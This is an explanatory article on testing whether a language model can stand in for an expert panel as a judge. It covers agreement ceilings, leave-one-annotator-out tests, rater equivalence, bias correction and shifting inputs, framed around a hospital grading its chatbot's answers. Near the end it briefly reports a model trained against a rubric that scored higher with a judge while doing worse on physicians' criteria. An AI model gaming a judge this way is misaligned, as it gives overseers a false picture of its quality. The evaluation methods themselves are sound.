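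Researchers can convert a judge's marks to the experts' scale if they have enough human scores. Bassett and colleagues fitted a curve to 330 human scores, requiring only that a higher jury score never convert to a lower one. This removed the average difference from the specialists, but it also narrowed the gap between the best and worst performers, counting the hospital's own doctors, from 29% to 13%. The ranking did not change, so the conversion matters little to a reader who only wants to know which model was best, but a claim that one model is "29% better" depends on whose scale it uses.

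### When the experts themselves are split

Agreement with an average is weak evidence of a judge's quality when the experts fall into two camps. Suppose eight of 16 examiners give an essay 5 out of 5 and the other eight give it 1, so the mean is 3. A judge that gives a 3 matches the mean exactly but agrees with none of the examiners. A judge that gives a 5 is two points off the mean, yet agrees with half of them. Which judge is better depends on why the examiners disagree, and that can't be worked out from agreement with the mean.

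Such cases disappear from some datasets. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which developers use to train and test reward models, include only the three most similar of up to five ratings, according to Narayanan's survey. Judges and people therefore appear more consistent than they would if all the ratings were included.

The experts used as the standard may also be wrong. Bassett and colleagues took the 20 cases on which the models disagreed most with the specialist panels and gave them to their most senior physicians, who saw the models' and panels' diagnoses before making their own. The jury then scored the models and the panels against these new diagnoses. GPT-5.1 scored 3.29 out of 5, the original specialist panels scored 2.57, and nine of the ten models outscored the panels. On these cases, a judge that agreed perfectly with the panels would have marked down many of the better diagnoses.

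These cases exaggerate how often this happens, because the researchers chose them for their large disagreements, where a panel's mistakes are much more likely to be found than among the other 280. Seeing the models' answers may also have influenced the senior physicians. But the cases matter for anyone using experts to measure a model about as good as they are. As the model improves, a larger share of its disagreements with the experts are the experts' errors, and a judge validated only by its agreement with those experts will count those errors against the model.

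## How to test whether a model can stand in for a panel

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to check its chatbot's answers to patients because its physicians don't have time to read thousands of them. The hospital can test whether the model can do this with a few physicians and about a hundred answers. The result may mislead if the hospital compares the model with the wrong people, ignores the noise in their ratings, or later uses the model on answers unlike those in the test.

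### Choosing the panel and the target

The hospital first has to decide whose judgement it wants. Physicians, nurses and patients may each agree among themselves about what makes a good answer but disagree with the other groups. This happened when experts and crowdworkers rated the same news summaries.

The right target depends on how the hospital will use the ratings. It needs the panel mode to block unacceptable answers, the answer distribution to send contested answers to a person, and the panel mean to report how often physicians accept the chatbot's answers.

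Researchers usually score a model against a panel's majority vote. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, argue that this is often wrong when experts can reasonably differ. They recommend scoring the model against one rater at a time and averaging the scores. Suppose physicians split 95 to 5 on four of ten answers and 55 to 45 on the other six. Model X sides with the majority on the four clear answers and with the minority on the six divided ones, and model Y does the opposite. Y scores higher against the majority vote (60% to 40%), but X scores higher when the scores against each physician are averaged (65% to 35%).

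| | Agreement with the majority vote | Agreement with a randomly chosen physician |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 40% | 65% |
| Model Y | 60% | 35% |

The majority vote favours Y, which contradicts almost every physician on the clearest cases.

When the true answer eventually becomes known, as when a biopsy shows whether a tumour was malignant, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the model against that answer instead of the panel's. Suppose experts are right on 90% of cases and a model agrees with them on 90%. The model could be right on every case, differing from the experts only where they are wrong, or right on just 80%, repeating all their mistakes and adding as many of its own. The researchers prove that no panel, however large, is guaranteed to give the model the same score as the true answers would.

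### The best score a model could get

Even a model that knew exactly what the profession thinks on average wouldn't correlate perfectly with the ratings of three physicians, because another three would have given somewhat different ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of a panel of k people from R₁, the correlation between two single members' ratings:

R_k = k × R₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × R₁]

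For the experts who rated how coherent the news summaries were, Narayanan puts R₁ at 0.559. The reliability of all three together is therefore

3 × 0.559 / (1 + 2 × 0.559) = 1.677 / 2.118 = 0.79

This means about 79% of the variation in the panel's averages comes from opinions that experts of this kind share, and the rest comes from the particular people on the panel. Even a perfect model could explain only the shared part. Since the share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, the highest correlation we should expect between a model and the panel's averages is √0.79, or about 0.89.

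| Experts on the panel | Reliability | Highest correlation to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

A correlation of 0.7 would therefore be close to perfect against one of these experts but well below perfect against the average of ten. Narayanan's largest judge reached a correlation of 0.568 on coherence. Dividing that by the ceiling of 0.89 gives about 0.64, which estimates the judge's correlation with what such experts think on average. Noise in the ratings therefore explains only a small part of the gap between 0.568 and a perfect correlation.

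A high ceiling doesn't show that the panel is measuring the right thing. The crowdworkers' ceiling for coherence was 0.91, slightly above the experts', although the crowdworkers' ratings hardly distinguished between the programs. If every physician on the hospital's panel preferred longer answers, their ratings would reliably measure length. One check is to mix in answers with known dangerous errors and see whether the panel marks them down.

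### Leaving out one annotator at a time

The hospital can compare a score with a ceiling, but it still needs a rule for deciding when a model is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes one based on whether the model matches the panel about as well as the panel's members do.

At least three people and the model rate the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. The researcher then leaves out each person in turn and checks, for each item, whether the model or that person comes closer to the other people's ratings. Suppose three physicians have rated 100 answers, and the researcher leaves out one of them, Adams. The model and Adams come equally close to the other two physicians' ratings on 70 answers, the model comes closer on 12, and Adams comes closer on 18. The model is then at least as good as Adams on 82% of the answers,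 and Adams is at least as good as the model on 88%.

Because a model is much cheaper than a physician, the test includes a cost allowance, ε. The model beats Adams if

0.82 > 0.88 − ε

by more than chance can explain. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With 0.2, the model has to exceed 68%, and a t-test on the 100 answers gives a probability of about 0.6% that a model outside the allowance would do this well by chance. The model therefore beats Adams, although Adams was the better match more often. With an allowance of 0.1, the probability is about 23% and the model doesn't beat Adams.

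The researcher repeats this for the other two physicians, with a stricter threshold for statistical significance because there are several tests. The winning rate is the share of physicians the model beats. The model passes if this rate is at least half, so with three physicians it has to beat at least two.

Whether a model passes depends heavily on the allowance. In an analysis of four models on ten datasets, almost all passed on almost every dataset with an allowance above 0.3, and almost none passed with one below 0.05. The suggested values are largest when experts do the rating, which makes sense if their time is the main expense but not if a mistake could harm a patient. Calderon and colleagues accept any value a researcher can justify, and list the consequences of mistakes among the reasons to consider. The hospital should choose its allowance before it sees the results.

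On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed with some prompting method. Results varied within a single task. When rating pictures of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A hospital that tested only an overall rating would miss this difference.

A model can also pass when its ratings depend little on the items. For the news summaries, 89% of the experts' ratings for factual consistency were 5s. Mistral 7B, a small model whose ratings barely correlated with the experts', also gave mostly 5s and was the only model to pass. The others gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives more weight to rare ratings, which would be important for a hospital whose chatbot seldom makes a dangerous mistake.

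### A test for panels whose members rate different items

In large projects, different people often rate different items, so a test can't leave out one person's ratings of the whole set. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) replace single ratings instead. They repeatedly draw a random sample of items with three human ratings each, swap one of the three for the model's, and compare agreement (measured by Krippendorff's alpha) before and after. The model passes if the increase in disagreement is reliably less than a tenth. For example, if the human ratings have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha must fall by less than 0.04 and stay above 0.56.

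In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than the human annotators and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. On one real dataset of small photographs with known correct labels, it accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 pairings, or in 95 with the best prompt for each. The dataset mattered more than the model or the prompt. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, even though people agreed almost perfectly on it (alpha 0.90).

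Passing the test means little if the human raters hardly agree. A model that answered at random began to pass when the human raters' alpha fell below 0.1, so the researchers recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The test also can't detect mistakes that the model shares with the raters.

A model can also pass without reproducing the panel's disagreements. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model for the test that leaves out one annotator gives the majority's answer to every item, or the mean if the ratings are numbers. A model can therefore get a perfect score while leaving out every minority view. For cases where the spread of ratings matters, Omar and colleagues propose a version that also fails a model if it makes the ratings agree too much, and another that tests each group of raters separately. On safety ratings of chatbot conversations, four models passed with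 all the raters together, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latino raters.

A team can rule out some tasks before it recruits anybody by checking whether several models agree with each other. Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, studied ten tasks, such as judging whether a variable's name suits its value. They found that models agreed with people more on the tasks where the models agreed more with each other. If the models disagree, a human panel is probably necessary. The team still has to run a test if they agree, since models may share a mistake.

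### How many people a model is worth

These tests show whether a model can replace one annotator, but the hospital wants to replace a whole panel, whose combined judgement is usually better than any one member's. To compare a model with a panel, Resnick and colleagues measure the model's rater equivalence, which is the number of people whose combined ratings would do as well as the model's.

To find a model's rater equivalence, a researcher sets aside one person's ratings as the standard, predicts them from the ratings of one other person, then two, then three, and scores each set of predictions. The scores form a curve that normally rises with the number of people, and the rater equivalence is the number of people at which the curve reaches the model's own score. A value of 1.96 means the model does as well as a panel with two people on 96% of items and one on the rest.

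| | Rater equivalence |
|---|---|
| Program that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments | 7.63 |
| The same program before correcting its probabilities | 4.24 |
| Reddit votes as a guide to which of two pictures people prefer | 2.39 |
| Program that predicts how credible people find news reports | 0.48 |

The method works for any source of ratings, although none of these is a language model. Among the reports the news program rated most credible, 83% of raters answered "certainly accurate", compared with 78% among those it rated least credible. One person's opinion on half of the reports would have been more informative than the program's ratings, even though the program had looked fairly useful in its original study, with precision and recall of 50% to 75%.

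A model can look better than it is if the researcher combines the human ratings poorly. If two people both prefer the left-hand picture, a naive method predicts that everybody will, and it scores very badly when somebody doesn't. With that method, Reddit's votes appeared to be worth 11.41 people instead of 2.39. Large estimates are also imprecise, because each additional person improves the predictions less, until adding more makes almost no difference.

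This method scores both the people and the model against the ratings of a person who was left out, so it doesn't need the group's true mean. The toxicity experiment, where a model's estimate was worth three to five women's opinions, relied on that mean.

### Correcting a model's average

If the hospital only needs to know how often physicians would accept the chatbot's answers, it can use a biased model and correct for the bias. The usual method is called prediction-powered inference. Suppose the model passes 72% of 1,000 answers. Physicians then judge a further 100, drawn at random from the same source. The model passes 70% of these and the physicians 62%, so the model is too lenient by 8 points. The corrected rate is

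72% − (70% − 62%) = 64%

One can also add 2 points to the physicians' 62%, because the model's pass rate was 2 points higher on the large sample than on the small one.

The corrected rate has two sources of error, the choice of the 1,000 answers and the choice of the 100. Its 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(V_model / 1,000 + V_gap / 100)

V_model is the variance of the model's verdicts, 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.20. V_gap is the variance of the difference between the model's and the physicians' verdicts. It equals the share of answers on which the two disagree, minus 0.08². If they disagree on 14 of the 100 answers (the model passes 11 that the physicians fail and fails 3 that the physicians pass), V_gap is 0.134 and the margin is 7.7 points.

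| Disagreements in 100 answers | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 8 | 6.0 points |
| 14 | 7.7 points |
| 30 | 11.0 points |
| Physicians' 100 verdicts, without the model | 9.5 points |

The model is 8 points too lenient on average in each of the first three rows, but its mistakes are more predictable in some rows than in others. When it disagrees with the physicians on 30 answers, the estimate is less precise than it would be without the model. Giving such a model less weight avoids this loss. With 14 disagreements, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one based on 153 physicians' verdicts alone.

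Precision still depends mostly on the scarce expert verdicts, and adding model verdicts helps only a little. With 14 disagreements, an unlimited number of model verdicts would reduce the margin only from 7.7 to 7.2 points, while increasing the number of physicians' verdicts from 100 to 400 would reduce it to 4.5.

The correction applies only to the average, so the hospital still doesn't know which answers the model wrongly passed. To compare two chatbots, the hospital also needs physicians' verdicts on a sample of each one's answers, because the model may wrongly pass one chatbot's answers more often than the other's.

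### When several ratings are defensible

A correction is only as good as the ratings behind it, and the way researchers ask for those ratings can distort them. Suppose ten physicians have to say whether an answer is alarming. Three think it is, three think it isn't, and four could defend either reply. If those four all choose "no", 30% of the panel rates the answer as alarming. A model could reproduce the same three-way split but output "yes" wherever either reply is defensible, which would give a rate of 70%. The hospital would then measure a 40-point gap that comes only from how the borderline ratings were resolved.

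Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, recommend letting raters mark every reply they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option for those who could defend both answers. In the example, the share accepting "yes" as reasonable would then be 70% for both the physicians and the model. The researchers prove that the missing information can't be recovered from single-choice ratings alone, even if raters make no mistakes.

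In their study of toxic comments, this affects which model agrees with the panel more often. The original raters could choose "toxic", but the available data combine "not toxic" with "hard to say", so nobody knows how many raters in that combined group would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the panel on whether to block a comment 61% of the time, and Mistral Small did so 6% of the time. If 30% would have, Claude agreed 55% of the time and Mistral 84%.

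The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The judge chosen using single-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than the judge chosen when raters could mark several replies.

Giving raters a complete set of options can also save experts' time. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with complete options led to as good a choice of judge as three ratings per item with incomplete options. But a single rating is unreliable for any particular item, as decisions based on one rating differed from those of the whole population of raters on 30% of items.

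The hospital should also report agreement separately for clear and divided answers. Narayanan cites work by Elangovan and colleagues (2025), who grouped items by how certain the human raters were and found that the usual comparison makes a model judge look better than it is on the uncertain ones. This is probably because people agree so little on those items that a model can easily seem as good as they are.

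### From tested questions to new ones

Every result so far applies to answers like the ones in the test. If only the mix of routine and contested answers changes, the hospital can recalculate the model's overall agreement with physicians. Suppose the model agrees with them on 90% of routine answers and 60% of contested ones. If 80% of the answers are routine, its overall agreement is 84%. If patients start asking harder questions and only half of the answers are routine, the expected agreement is 75%. This calculation works only if the test included enough answers of both kinds and the model still agrees with physicians as often on each kind.

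That second condition can fail once people rely on the model. Resnick and colleagues describe a "fixed environment fallacy", the assumption that the items stay the same whoever judges them. Authors who know that a language model reviews their papers may start to write for it. A chatbot's answers can also change when a developer uses the judge to improve it. In one case, a model trained against a rubric scored higher with a related judge but did worse on the physicians' criteria. Testing the judge on the chatbot's old answers would not reveal this.

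Testing a model on a new subject is harder still, because there may be no expert judgements to compare with. The legal model trained on appeals-court cases did much worse on Supreme Court cases, although the tasks overlapped. Someone who wants to predict economists' views on a tariff announced this morning can only test the model on earlier questions. The most informative questions are those economists answered after the model's knowledge cutoff, since the results can't have been in its training data. Even then, the tester has to assume that the new tariff is no more unusual than the earlier questions were when they were new.

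While the model is in use, the safest approach is to keep asking experts to judge a small random sample of current items, and to repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the chatbot changes. In the example above, 100 verdicts from physicians each month would be enough to keep correcting the pass rate to within about 8 percentage points, but not to rule out rare, serious mistakes. If the physicians find no dangerous answer among 100 that the model passed, the true rate of dangerous answers among those it passes could still be as high as 3%.
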